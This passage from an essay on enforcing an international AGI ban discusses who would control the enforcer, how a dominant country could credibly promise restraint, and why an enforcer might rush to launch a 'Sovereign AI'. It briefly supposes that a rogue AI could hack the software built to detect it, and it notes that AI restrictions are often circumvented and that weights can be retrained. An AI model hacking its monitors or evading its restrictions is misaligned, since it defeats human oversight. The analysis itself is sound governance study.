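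One reader worried about false alarms, and asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, since firing a pulse weapon into another country would look very much like a missile attack. Another argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it.

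Critch and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different stages. Critch's argument is about who builds the system, and it is persuasive on that point, because a project that many governments join openly is less alarming than a secret one. Yudkowsky's question is about who runs the system afterwards, and Critch's example doesn't answer it. If China controls the devices on its soil, it can decline to fire them at a Chinese laboratory. If another party can fire them without China's permission, that party has power over China. Having many institutions build the system doesn't remove the choice between these two arrangements, although it does give the institutions a chance to agree on limits before the system exists.

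### Whether a dominant country could promise restraint

Other countries might tolerate a very powerful enforcer if they could trust it to do nothing but enforce. Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar promise of restraint in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They imagine that the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to easily end another country's independence, which they call "trampling". A rival that feared this might attack first, so the United States would want to convince the rival that it would hold back.

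Two things make the promise hard to believe. The United States would be making it while it still needed other countries, but would have to keep it after it no longer did. American leaders could also change, either because new people took office or because great power changed the people already there. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that might make a promise more believable:

| Kind of cost | How it might work | Main weakness |
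|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Leaders make a public pledge and lose their reputation if they break it | A dominant country may no longer care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | The country pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive country would pay too, to avoid being attacked while it prepared |
| Instalment costs | The country commits itself to paying later, whatever it does | An aggressive country would again be willing to pay |
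| Reducible costs | The country deposits assets and recovers them only if it keeps its promise | Dominance may be worth more than any deposit |

The deposit looks the most promising, because it gives the country a material reason to keep its promise. But the deposit may not grow along with the temptation to break that promise. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of America's annual output today, and would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

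The United States could go further and make trampling impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refused to help with it. This would be very hard to do reliably. Users often get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it. A rival would also need to be sure there was no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that followed the restriction might make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons, or help to build a successor that lacked it.

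Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is an even chance that such dominance is possible, an even chance that the United States will get it if so, and an even chance that the United States would then trample China. The risk of China being trampled is one in eight. If diplomacy and other measures halve only the last chance, the risk falls to one in sixteen, which might be too low to justify a war. A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, and then the promise has to hold for only a few years.

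A country that enforced a ban on AGI would find it harder to promise restraint. It could not give up the ability to strike other countries' data centres, because the ban would depend on that ability. It would also stop its rivals from developing the technology they needed to catch up, so they could not assume its dominance was temporary. The promise would have to last as long as the ban, through many changes of leader. A deposit held by several other countries might help for a while, but no known arrangement would make the promise reliable for decades.

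### The temptation to build what the enforcer forbids

The Authority proposed in 1946 would itself have done research on atomic explosives. Baruch and the consultants considered this essential, since only the best-informed organisation could spot a new route to the bomb. An AI enforcer would need expertise for the same reason. It would have to know which training methods worked, test suspect models and perhaps use powerful AI to search for hidden projects. Its staff would therefore keep skills that other people were losing.

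They would also have very little competition. A laboratory in a race needs an enormous effort to stay ahead, but if everyone else has stopped, a small secret project inside the enforcing agency could gain a decisive lead. Its leaders could tell themselves that they were the most responsible people to have it. The consultants' safeguards (an international staff, plants in many countries and regular reports to governments) would make a secret project harder, but a government that already controlled the agency could get around them. Mutual inspection between rivals offers better protection because each has a strong motive to catch the other, but it works only while neither is dominant.

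Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that an enforcer with no outside rivals might still be in a hurry. His scenario is deliberately optimistic. A group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence over several generations build a limited AI. It removes every outside threat and gives them unlimited time to design a "Sovereign AI", a far more powerful system that would shape the future. A majority of the group can vote to launch the Sovereign AI or to take away a member's vote.

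The newest and cleverest generation then discovers that the enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its votes, so it has a reason to persuade them to launch an existing design at once, before anyone has studied it properly. Cederborg calls this internal time pressure.

The design may have a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg gives the example of a proposed AI that would act on a negotiated version of what all humanity wants. The proposal was well known for years before anyone noticed that it would give extra influence to people who wanted to hurt others. People who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal may not be good at spotting flaws in that goal.

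Cederborg's second example doesn't require enhanced humans. Suppose a country's voters control the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign AI with a two-thirds majority. If 70% of them favour one design but their share falls by one percentage point a year, they will lose the power to launch it in a little over three years. They may decide to risk launching it while they can.

Neither example shows that an enforcer would rush. Members of the newest generation might confess, and voters might prefer losing an argument to risking everyone's lives. Requiring voters to approve a launch twice, ten years apart, could also help. The shrinking majority would gain nothing by hurrying, because it would have lost its two-thirds by the second vote. The majority could still try to repeal the rule first, so the rule would need protection from the people who controlled the AI.
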